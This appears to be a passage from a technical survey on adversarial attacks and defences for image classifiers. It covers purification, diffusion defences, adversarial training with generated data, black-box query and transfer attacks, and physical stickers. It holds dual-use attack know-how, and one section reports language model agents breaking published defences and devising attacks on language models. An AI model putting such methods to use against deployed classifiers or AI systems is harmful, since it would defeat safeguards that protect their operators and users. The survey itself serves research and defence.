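In return, a trained cleaner can be reused with other classifiers. Li and colleagues trained a cleaner with one MNIST classifier and put it in front of three other convolutional networks, which then had between 88% and 91% accuracy under PGD. With a fully connected network, accuracy was only 71.8% under PGD and 79.7% on clean images. Training the cleaner with three classifiers at once raised these figures to 85.4% and 95.0%. They left reuse on CIFAR-10 to future work, so it is unclear whether this advantage holds on photographs.

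### Defences that optimise on every image

Other designers went back to running an optimisation for each image, often starting from a classifier that was already robust. Some of these defences alter the image, while others alter the classifier's weights or activations. Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, except for Chen's, which they tested at 2/255. The table names each defence by its first designer and gives robust accuracy in percent. The last column is the same classifier without the defence:

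| Defence | What it adjusts | Running time | Reported | Re-measured | Classifier alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kang | Activations | 2× | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Chen | Activations | 59× | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Wu | Image | 46× | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Alfarra | Image | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Shi | Image | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Qian | Image | 4× | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Hwang | Image | 40× | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
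| Mao | Image | 407× | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Yoon | Image | 176× | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

Every reported figure was too high, and four of the defences made a robust classifier slightly worse. Alfarra's defence is the clearest example of how a method can look effective without making the classifier more robust. It shifts each image in the direction that makes the classifier more confident in its first guess. This can't change the predicted label, so the decision boundary stays where it was, but it flattens the loss that PGD maximises. An attack that uses only the final label left accuracy at 66.6% with or without the defence.

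Some of the inflated figures came from the way AutoAttack handles failed attacks. Several designers of defences had made adversarial images on the undefended classifier and then fed them to the defended one. AutoAttack returns the original image when an attack fails, so on a robust classifier most of the "attacked" images were clean. Kang's defence scored 60.9% on these images, but 52.2% when Croce, Gowal and colleagues included the perturbed images from failed attacks.

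Yoon's defence was the only one with a large real gain, from 0% to 33.7%. It adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a trained denoiser. Yoon had used BPDA to approximate the gradient, though every step was differentiable, so an attacker could compute it directly.

### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is trained to reverse the gradual addition of noise. Starting from pure noise, it can generate an image by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues turned this into a purifier called DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. DiffPure adds a moderate amount of noise to the incoming image x′,

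x(t*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · noise

and then runs the diffusion model backwards from that point to remove it. The classifier labels the result. The setting t* runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost nothing but noise), and α falls as t* rises. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs to see an adversarial example in training.

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, but with too much, the diffusion model has to generate the picture's content itself and may turn a cat into a dog. Nie and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best t* was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack.

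"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" proves that the distributions of clean and attacked images get closer as noise increases, but not that they are close enough at t* = 0.1. A rough calculation suggests they may not be. With a common noise schedule, the noise at t* = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise in each pixel is about five times the perturbation. However, over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the perturbation has an l2 length of about 3.3 after scaling by √α. The noise along the perturbation's direction still has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the perturbation is about ten times the noise in that direction. Only an attack can test whether the diffusion model removes it.

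### Better gradients for the attacker

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% accuracy for DiffPure under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same architecture scored 65.2% without extra real data. DiffPure also resisted kinds of attack that defeat adversarial training. When the attacker warped the image slightly instead of changing pixel values, its accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 4.8% for a network trained against l-infinity attacks.

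These results depended on how the attacker computed the gradient. Backpropagation must store the intermediate values from every denoising step, which quickly fills a GPU's memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation and uses the same amount of memory however many steps there are. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver's accuracy.

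Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected the solver. A diffusion model can remove the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so they built a shortened copy of the purifier, ran ordinary backpropagation through that, and tested the resulting images on the full defence. These are DiffPure's accuracies at 8/255 with the same classifier architecture:

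| Attack | Source of the gradient | Accuracy | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BPDA with EOT | Purifier treated as the identity | 81.4% | Nie and colleagues |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.4% | Lee and Kim |
| AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.6% | Nie and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | Shortened purifier | 63.6% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD with EOT | Shortened purifier | 46.8% | Lee and Kim |

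The last figure is 19 points below the best adversarially trained network in Lee and Kim's comparison, which kept 66.0% accuracy under PGD. Both groups tested DiffPure on only 512 images, which adds a sampling error of about two points, far too little to explain the drop.

For a larger classifier, the original figure of 71.3% fell to 51.1% in Lee and Kim's test. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8% for an attack that uses the full gradient.

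BPDA does badly here because a diffusion purifier is very different from the identity function. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that these purifiers make large structured changes even to clean images, whereas blurring or JPEG compression returns something close to its input. The diffusion model's 90.6% on faces in the StyleGAN2 comparison was also measured with a BPDA attack, so it is probably too high.

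Lee and Kim's tests also contradicted two earlier recommendations. The first was to steer the denoising so that the result stays close to the incoming image, as the purifier GDMP does. This raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to as much as 93.8% but lowered accuracy under their attack from 38.4% to 6.9%, presumably because staying close to the attacked image preserves the attack. The second, from Nie and colleagues, was to put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Purification lowered such a classifier's robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%, and to 53.0% with more noise.

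They proposed their own purifier, which adds and removes noise in eight rounds, with less noise in the early rounds. It scored 55.8% on CIFAR-10, still behind adversarial training. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it scored 42.2%, ahead of the best adversarially trained network in the comparison at 39.1%. The CIFAR-10 version takes 470 denoising steps, too many for the attacker to backpropagate through in full, so these attacks again used a shortened copy. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack that computes the gradient through an entire diffusion purifier, apparently this one. It reduced accuracy to 28.1% on 64 images that the defence had classified correctly, or about 20% after allowing for the defence's errors on clean images. This result is only loosely comparable with the 42.2% because the attack was tested on so few images and possibly had a larger budget.

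### Removal or randomness

Much of DiffPure's remaining robustness may come from randomness. Nie and colleagues tested a version that denoises without randomness, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. Since the adjoint attack was weak, the drop could mean either that randomness protects the classifier or that it hampered the attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues for the first explanation, attributing the robustness to randomness rather than to removing the perturbation.

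The 2026 study of purifiers also found that purification rarely returns an attacked image to its original state. More often, it weakens small changes to the input or turns them into changes in one consistent direction. A weakened perturbation may be harmless to the classifier, but an attacker who knows the consistent direction may be able to exploit it.

### Certified guarantees

All of these accuracies are empirical upper bounds. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the label, so it gives a lower bound that later attacks can't reduce.

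Adding noise makes one kind of certificate possible, called randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of the image with different random noise of standard deviation σ, classifies each, and takes a majority vote. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, the vote stays the same for every perturbation with an l2 size below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, the guaranteed radius is about 0.5. In practice the defender estimates p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

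An ordinary classifier handles noisy images badly, which makes p small. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model to denoise each copy first. Without retraining anything, they certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.5, 14 points above the previous record.

That budget is much smaller than those in the empirical tests. An ImageNet classifier typically takes about 150,000 pixel values, so an l2 change of 0.5 spread evenly moves each value by a third of one level out of 255. The l-infinity budget of 4/255 in Lee and Kim's ImageNet tests allows an l2 change of about 6.1, twelve times as much. The 71% is therefore consistent with their much lower figures. It doesn't apply to DiffPure, which purifies an image once and takes no vote.

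### Purification in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still designing diffusion purifiers, including *NADD* and *TARO* (2026). According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), such purifiers remain hard to evaluate because they make random choices and a full gradient takes a lot of computation. The same paper cites evidence that early tests overestimated their robustness. Lee and Kim recommend backpropagating through the whole defence where memory allows, using a shortened copy where it doesn't, and choosing PGD with EOT over AutoAttack.

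Researchers still use weak tests. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) is mainly about stripping protective perturbations from images so that generative models can edit them, but it also tests its purifier as a defence for classifiers. It reports that both its purifier and DiffPure substantially restore accuracy under AutoAttack, but the attack doesn't differentiate through the purifier. Shen and colleagues tested APE-GAN against the same kind of uninformed attacker in 2017. A full test takes far more computation, since the attack in *Keep It Real* ran for two days on two data-centre GPUs to process its 64 images.

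## Using generators to train the classifier

Defense-GAN and the purifiers keep a generator in front of the classifier, where an attacker can study it. A designer can instead use a generator during training and then discard it. Researchers have trained generators to produce perturbations, used discriminators to shape what the classifier learns, and added generated images to the training set. Only the added images have brought large gains under AutoAttack, and the best of these images come from diffusion models, not GANs.

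### Generating the perturbations

Adversarial training needs a fresh perturbation for every image, and PGD has to search for each one. Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, replaced the search with a network G that outputs a perturbation in one pass. Its input is Δ, the gradient of the classifier's probability for the correct label. FGSM would take the sign of a similar gradient, whereas G learns what to do with it by minimising

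F_y(x + G(Δ)) + c · ‖G(Δ)‖²

Here F_y is the probability of the correct label, and c sets the penalty for large perturbations. The classifier trains on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images, and training alternates between one update to the classifier and one to G. This setup resembles a GAN, but it has no discriminator, and G generates perturbations rather than whole images.

When Lee and colleagues trained the generator G against a fixed classifier, G's small perturbations did more damage than fast-gradient perturbations of the same size. Classifiers trained alongside G also resisted attack better than classifiers trained on FGSM images. But every robustness test used a single gradient step, and the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier was only about 77% accurate on clean images.

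A classifier that resists G may still fail against a stronger search. If G stays within the perturbation budget, then

L(θ, x + G(Δ), y) ≤ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Adversarial training tries to lower the right-hand side, but training with G lowers only the left. Suppose two perturbations fool the classifier on some image, with losses of 2.0 and 1.5. G produces the one with the higher loss, and training lowers that loss to 0.1. Unless G switches to the other perturbation, the training loss will be low even though PGD can still reach a loss of 1.5. If G does switch, the classifier may become vulnerable to the original perturbation again.

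Lee and colleagues expected G to keep up as long as the classifier changed slowly. But they set the classifier's learning rate a thousand times higher than G's, so G may well have lagged behind. The penalty also doesn't cap the size of the perturbation, so the classifier doesn't train against any particular perturbation budget.

*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) argues for learned attackers on the grounds that multi-step gradient attacks tend to produce perturbations that lack variety. But on the RobustBench leaderboard, a 2019 network trained against a generator of varied attacks has 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.0% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The 2019 network is much smaller, which may explain part of the gap.

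### Hiding the attack from a discriminator

Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), in *GanDef*, kept PGD as the attacker and added a discriminator D. It reads the classifier's logits z and guesses whether the image was clean or attacked, a fact they call s. The classifier C tries to label images correctly while making D's guesses as poor as possible:

min over C, max over D of E[−log q_C(z|x)] − γ · E[−log q_D(s|z)]

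The first term is the classification loss and the second is the discriminator's loss, weighted by γ. With γ = 0, this is adversarial training on clean and attacked images.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited capacity, the ideal solution is a classifier that labels images correctly and whose logits show no trace of the attack. Logits without that trace don't guarantee correct labels. Suppose an attack makes the classifier label every cat a dog and every dog a cat. With equal numbers of both, the logits of attacked images could have exactly the same distribution as those of clean ones, so the discriminator could do no better than chance even though every label would be wrong. The discriminator also learns only from the attack used in training.

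These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, at a budget of 8/255. Mixed PGD training uses the same clean and attacked images as GanDef but has no discriminator:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD images only | 82.1 | 56.2 | 51.5 | 48.3 |
| Mixed PGD | 83.7 | 52.2 | 47.1 | 43.5 |
| GanDef | 84.1 | 54.1 | 49.2 | 45.6 |
| GanDef-Comb | 64.0 | 87.6 | 80.4 | 73.6 |

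Adding the discriminator to mixed PGD training seems to raise robust accuracy by about two points, but leaving out the clean images instead raises it by nearly five. GanDef is therefore less robust than plain PGD training, though its accuracy on clean images is two points higher.

GanDef-Comb keeps the discriminator after training and uses it to flag attacked images. Its accuracy is higher under FGSM than on clean images, so flagged attacks apparently count as correct. Liu and colleagues calculate that it has the best overall accuracy when more than 41.7% of incoming images are adversarial, a condition few real systems are likely to meet.

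They also don't describe any attack on the discriminator. A white-box attacker could maximise both the classifier's loss and the discriminator's confidence that the image is clean, since gradients pass through both networks. The design also has a conflict, because GanDef-Comb relies on the discriminator to detect attacks after training the classifier to defeat it. If training had reached its ideal solution, the discriminator would do no better than chance.

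### Attacking the discriminator of a GAN

In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh (2018) turned the discriminator into the robust classifier. They had found that adversarial training works much better on training images than on test images. In an adversarially trained VGG16, the gradient of the loss stayed small around training images but kept growing around test images. They hoped a generator would fill the space between training examples with new images.

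Their discriminator has one output for "real or generated" and another for the class. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Perturb the real images with PGD.
2. Train the discriminator to tell these from generated images and to classify the real ones.
3. Train the generator to draw images that pass as real and receive the intended class.
4. When the GAN is finished, fine-tune the class output on PGD-attacked versions of both real and generated images.

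Training the discriminator on attacked images also helps the generator. If a tiny change can make a fake look real to the discriminator, the generator can fool it without producing better images. Liu and Hsieh report that the GAN converged three to seven times faster with this training.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under what Liu and Hsieh call a strong attack rose from 29.6% with adversarial training to 36.4%. On 143 ImageNet classes, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, it rose from 8.3% to 13.7% at a budget of about 4/255. But clean accuracy on those images also rose, from 20.1% to 32.4%. The attack left about 42% of the initially correct answers intact in both networks, so at this budget the gain seems to come from higher clean accuracy rather than from correct answers being harder to overturn. Liu and Hsieh also tested only with PGD.

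### Extra images for adversarial training

The fine-tuning step of Rob-GAN can be used without the joint training that precedes it. Any generator can be trained on the original images and used to produce a large set of new images. The classifier then goes through standard adversarial training on both sets.

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, compared several generators this way. Each had seen only the CIFAR-10 training set and supplied a million images, which an ordinary classifier labelled. The robust classifier was a WRN-28-10, a wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the standard width. FID measures how far the generated images are, as a group, from real ones, so lower is better. These are the accuracies at 8/255, under AutoAttack and a further battery of attacks:

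| Source of extra images | Kind of model | FID | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 54.4% |
| Gaussian | Random blurs | 117.6 | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | Variational autoencoder | 26.4 | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | GAN | 13.8 | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | 2.6 | 58.2% |
| DDPM | Diffusion model | 3.2 | 60.7% |

The better GAN added 3.7 points and the diffusion model added 6.3. The Gaussian images, which Gowal and colleagues made by fitting a normal distribution to the pixels of each class, helped slightly even though they look like little more than coloured smears. BigGAN's images added only 0.6 points more than these, barely above the 0.4-point spread between training runs.

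StyleGAN2 has a lower FID than the diffusion model but helped less, so FID doesn't capture everything that matters. Gowal and colleagues wanted images that are varied and don't duplicate the training set. They took samples from each generator and checked whether the closest match to each was a training image, a test image or another sample. For BigGAN, 70% of the samples were closest to other samples, which suggests that they were unrealistic or too alike. The figure was 45% for StyleGAN2 and 42% for the diffusion model. The difference between these last two is small compared with a gap of 2.6 points in robust accuracy, and Gowal and colleagues call the distance measure inaccurate.

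The diffusion images raised robust accuracy to 58.2% even when the classifier that labelled them was only 74.5% accurate.

### Why copies of the same data help

Generated images help train the classifier, even though the generator's only information about cats or ships comes from the 50,000 pictures it was trained on. Overfitting is part of the explanation. An adversarially trained network soon begins to memorise the attacked training images, and its robustness on test images then falls.

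Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture. They used a newer diffusion model, EDM, and trained every network for 400 epochs. Each epoch still contained 50,000 images, some real and some generated, so extra images did not mean longer training. These are the AutoAttack accuracies at the best point in training and at the end:

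| Generated images available | Best point | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Without generated images, training has to stop early to avoid losing nine points of robust accuracy. Adding a million generated images prevents this drop and raises robust accuracy by another nine points. Adding more makes little difference unless the network also trains for longer. With 20 million images, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3% by training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400.

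For a single generator, better images clearly help. EDM images with an FID of 35.5 gave 57.8% robust accuracy, and those with an FID of 1.8 gave 63.4%. The effect of image quality is less clear across different kinds of generator, since the EDM images with an FID of 35.5 did almost as well as the StyleGAN2 images in the earlier experiment. Both experiments started from 54.4% without generated images, but EDM had the advantage of producing images for a requested class.

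Sometimes most of the gain comes from real images that the generator was trained on but the classifier was not. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a network trained without generated images had a robust accuracy of 21.6%. Wang and colleagues raised this to 23.4% with a generator trained on TinyImageNet alone, and to 31.3% with one trained on ImageNet.

On the full ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.9 points from generated images, reaching 45.3% at 4/255. ImageNet has over a million real pictures, so overfitting may be less of a problem there. The team also added only about four generated images for every real one, compared with at least 20 on CIFAR-10.

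### How much comes from the GAN

The record networks for CIFAR-10 show how much each ingredient contributes. Their budget is 8/255 throughout, and the accuracies are percentages:

| Year | Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | None | 85.3 | 57.1 |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 1 million (DDPM) | 86.9 | 63.6 |
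| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million (DDPM) | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million (EDM) | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | Over 316 million | 300 million | 93.7 | 73.7 |

A network with ordinary training scores 0.0% on this test, so adversarial training on real images accounts for the first 57 points. In the same architecture, generated images and longer training added nine more points by 2021, and the switch to EDM added nearly five. Extra real photographs had previously raised the same network to 65.9%, but they came from a collection its owners have withdrawn because it contained offensive images.

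None of these networks trained on images from a GAN. The best evidence for what a GAN can add is still the 3.7-point gain from StyleGAN2 on a smaller network, about 60% of the diffusion model's gain. A newer GAN might do better, but diffusion models have also improved. The two approaches have also partly merged. One generator in the 2024 study guides a diffusion model with a discriminator trained to tell real images from generated ones.

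*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier's internal features to align with those of a diffusion model. According to the paper, this consistently improves adversarial training beyond what generated images achieve alone.

### Scaling up, and where it stops

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the largest network in the table. They first trained hundreds of smaller networks to find out how the loss depends on the number of weights N and the number of training images D:

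loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

The constants come from fitting the formula to the training runs, and B and E depend on the quality of the generated images. Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E. If the generated images are good, the best way to use ten times as much computation is to about triple both the number of weights and the number of images.

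By this measure, the 2023 record network was too large for its data. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size, with 79 million weights, to 93.1% clean and 71.6% robust accuracy. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy, so real images are not essential for training the classifier once the generator has learned from them.

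The formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre GPUs. The prediction extrapolates far beyond any network anyone has trained, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

To see what causes the ceiling, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. They judged 727 invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. If people labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling.

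The study is small and its participants were not independent, but it suggests that a budget of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change what a 32 by 32 picture shows, at least when the attack targets a robust network. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

### Testing the result

These gains are easier to check than those of most defences described so far, because the generator isn't used after training. The trained classifier is an ordinary network with no cleaner, randomness or broken gradient, so none of RobustBench's exclusions apply.

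Wang and colleagues consider AutoAttack reliable for networks of this kind, and their results support this. The WRN-28-10 trained with a million EDM images kept 64.6% accuracy under 40-step PGD and 63.4% under AutoAttack, a far smaller gap than any in the comparison of channel-suppression methods.

Designers who aim for the same leaderboard may end up with networks fitted to its particular attacks, so Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks.

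In November 2020, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 65.9% and used extra real images. In 2024, MeanSparse raised the robust accuracy of the leading networks to 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and 62.1% on ImageNet, though masked gradients may account for part of the gain. Later submissions may have surpassed both 2024 results.

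## What changes when the classifier is deployed

Evaluators usually run white-box tests, which give the attacker the classifier's weights. But a company that runs a classifier on its own servers can keep the weights secret, so users only send images and receive answers. A defence that fails a white-box test might still be useful in that setting. Defense-GAN, for example, failed almost completely on MNIST under the best white-box attack but kept more than 90% accuracy against images made on a substitute network, although the substitute-network attack was weak.

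### Attacking without the weights

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network, computes adversarial examples on it and sends them to the real classifier. The substitute doesn't have to be accurate. For example, if the real classifier has weights (1, 3) and the attacker's copy has weights (1, 2), the signs agree, so the best l-infinity attack is the same for both. In the l2 norm, following the copy's weights moves the input (1, 0.1) only 1% further to reach the real boundary than following the real weights would.

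In a query attack, the attacker sends altered versions of one picture to the classifier and learns from its outputs. If the classifier returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient. Raising the first input of the linear classifier by 0.01 changes the score from 1.30 to 1.31, and raising only the second by the same amount changes it from 1.30 to 1.33, so the weights are 1 and 3. Repeating this for all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would take 3,073 queries per gradient, so practical attacks use random search or rougher estimates.

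If the classifier returns only labels, the attacker can start from a picture that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original. Ten queries are enough to locate the decision boundary by repeated halving, to within a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. The attacker then moves along the boundary, looking for a point closer to the original.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks and defences (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), reports that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. It cites a single paper for this figure, and attacking a defended classifier may take more. Random pruning, for instance, can make a classifier give different labels to the same image near the decision boundary. An attacker who repeats each query 20 times and takes a majority vote would need 20,000 queries instead of 1,000.

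An operator can also limit queries. If each account can submit 100 pictures a day, a 1,000-query attack takes ten days with one account or one day with ten. But query limits don't stop an attacker who trains a substitute model on public data.

### Nine defences against a substitute

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues tested nine defences against transfer attacks in *Beware the Black-Box*. The weaker attacker trained a substitute model on the original training data without querying the defence. The stronger, adaptive attacker replaced the original labels with the defended classifier's predictions, so that the substitute would imitate the defence. They varied the adaptive attacker's share of the training data from 1% to 100%, and measured how many percentage points more accurate each defence was than an undefended network under the same attack.

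On each dataset, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points against the adaptive attacker with all the data. Only BUZz gained more than 25 points on both. It uses several classifiers, each of which applies a different secret transformation to the picture, and rejects the picture unless they all agree. Under the attack that worked best on undefended networks, its strongest version gained 67 points on CIFAR-10 and 81 on Fashion-MNIST. That version lost 17 and 16 points of accuracy on clean pictures, respectively, and an operator needs a way to handle the pictures it rejects.

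Mahmood and colleagues call gains below 25 points marginal. That is harsh, since 20 points could matter to an operator, but some gains were close to zero. The k-winners-take-all network did about as well as an undefended one or slightly worse. ComDefend, which cleans images with an auto-encoder, made little difference on CIFAR-10 and gained an average of about 9 points on Fashion-MNIST.

None of the nine was DeepCloak, SAP or Defense-GAN, but earlier results suggest how two similar defences would perform. Adversarial images made using the original network usually fooled SAP too. Many operators start from a public pre-trained network, so an attacker may already have a close copy. Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet, whose auto-encoders were secret, by training their own.

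### The attacker's costs

A defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it, because the attack may then take too much computation to be worthwhile. The white-box attack on a diffusion purifier in *Keep It Real* used about 1.5 GPU-hours per image, which might deter someone trying to get one banned picture past a filter.

Many real attackers also use much simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face recognition service ID.me in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, or submitted deepfakes or pictures of someone else, mostly to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, US prosecutors said a man used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

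In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack, according to the summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). They also examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real sites. Among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation.

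This sample could easily miss the strongest attacks. An attacker who optimises an image can push it well past the decision boundary, so the detector would misclassify the page with high confidence and never mark it as uncertain. If attackers rely on wigs and cropping, defences against tiny pixel changes offer little protection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detection, arguing that most defences against gradient attacks add little for the resources they require.

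Secrecy is also hard to maintain. An attacker who gets a phone or camera also gets the classifier inside it, and an insider can copy the weights file. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers evaded ProofPoint's email filter by training their own model and using what they learned from it against the real system.

An attacker may also need to compute an attack only once. A picture that fools a deterministic classifier will keep fooling it until someone changes the classifier. Universal perturbations are single patterns that cause errors when added to most images, and they often work on several network architectures. If one such pattern takes 1,000 GPU-hours to compute and the attacker uses it on a million images, the computation per image is negligible.

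### Language models as attackers

Beating a defence also takes skill, which may be scarcer than computing time. AutoAdvExBench measures whether language model agents have that skill. Carlini and colleagues tried to run the code of 211 published defences, but could not get most of them working within a few hours. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

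In the mid-2025 conference version, Carlini and colleagues improved on the early 2025 results given in a previous section. Their ensemble of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. The strongest single model in that version, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% and 79%.

These rates understate what the agents can do, because some of the defences work. The benchmark includes a network trained with TRADES that has 85% clean accuracy, and the best attack in the early version reduced its accuracy to 57%. If the network's true robust accuracy is above 43%, no attack on it could meet the benchmark's definition of success.

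The early agents did well against some of the defences described in previous sections. They cut MagNet's accuracy from 71% to 0.1% and a k-winners-take-all network's from 85% to 2%. But none reduced the accuracy of Yoon's purifier, which Croce, Gowal and colleagues had brought to 33.7%. Software was also a major obstacle. The agents broke none of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library.

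Published attacks on some of these defences already existed, and the models might have seen them in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since giving the agent the attack paper didn't significantly improve its success rate.

The agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. A defence that is safe only because few people know how to break it will therefore lose value as agents improve, while one that makes each image take a lot of work to attack will lose less. Agents may also invent better attacks. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though against language models rather than image classifiers.

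### Stickers, glasses and other large changes

An l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows tiny changes to every pixel, but not the large changes that a printed sticker makes to a few. Suppose a sticker covers 2% of a 224 by 224 colour picture and changes those pixel values by half their range. Each change is 16 times the l-infinity limit, and the total l2 change is about 27, compared with about 12 when every value in the picture changes by 8/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore provides no guarantee against the sticker, even though a person would still recognise the object.

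Vassilev and colleagues describe black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs, and printed glasses frames that let the wearer evade a face recognition system or impersonate someone else. A printed attack has to work at different distances and angles and in different light. Its designers can therefore average over these conditions, just as they would average over a defence's random choices.

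A classifier that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to another. For example, the network trained against l-infinity attacks failed when the attacker warped the image slightly.

### What it costs to run the defence

Defences also differ in how much they slow the classifier down. DeepCloak's mask adds no delay, because the operator can set the matching weights in the final layer to zero. SAP draws random numbers in every layer, and averaging its output over 100 runs takes about 100 times the computation of a single run. Defense-GAN takes about 0.7 seconds to process a 28 by 28 pixel image, so keeping up with a camera that takes 30 such images a second would require about 21 GPUs.

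Lost clean accuracy may cost more than the delay, since most pictures are probably not attacks. If a defence loses L points on clean images and gains G points on attacked ones, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of attacked images exceeds

L / (L + G)

The table applies this to weak attacks from the original tests, which didn't fully account for the defence. Accuracies are percentages, without and with the defence:

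| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Break-even share of attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepCloak, 1% masked, CIFAR-10 | 94.3 → 93.7 | 29.6 → 39.2 | 6% |
| SAP-100, CIFAR-10 | 89.8 → 83.3 | 31.0 → 50.8 | 25% |
| Defense-GAN, Fashion-MNIST | 92 → 81 | 36.5 → 47.9 | 49% |

The comparison is rough because the attacks differ and the Defense-GAN figures come from two papers with different classifiers. It also weights all errors equally. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, SAP's break-even share drops from 25% to about 0.3%. But against an attacker who can reduce SAP's accuracy to 0.1%, SAP provides almost no gain to offset its lower accuracy on clean images.

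Random defences can also give different answers for the same picture. Mahmood and colleagues report that the clean accuracy of one such defence, Barrage of Random Transforms, may vary by a few percentage points between runs of the test set. This makes complaints and errors harder to investigate, and it helps an attacker who can retry. A picture that fools the classifier 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. An operator could derive the random numbers from the picture and a secret key, so that the same file always gets the same answer, but an attacker could still get new random numbers by changing one pixel.

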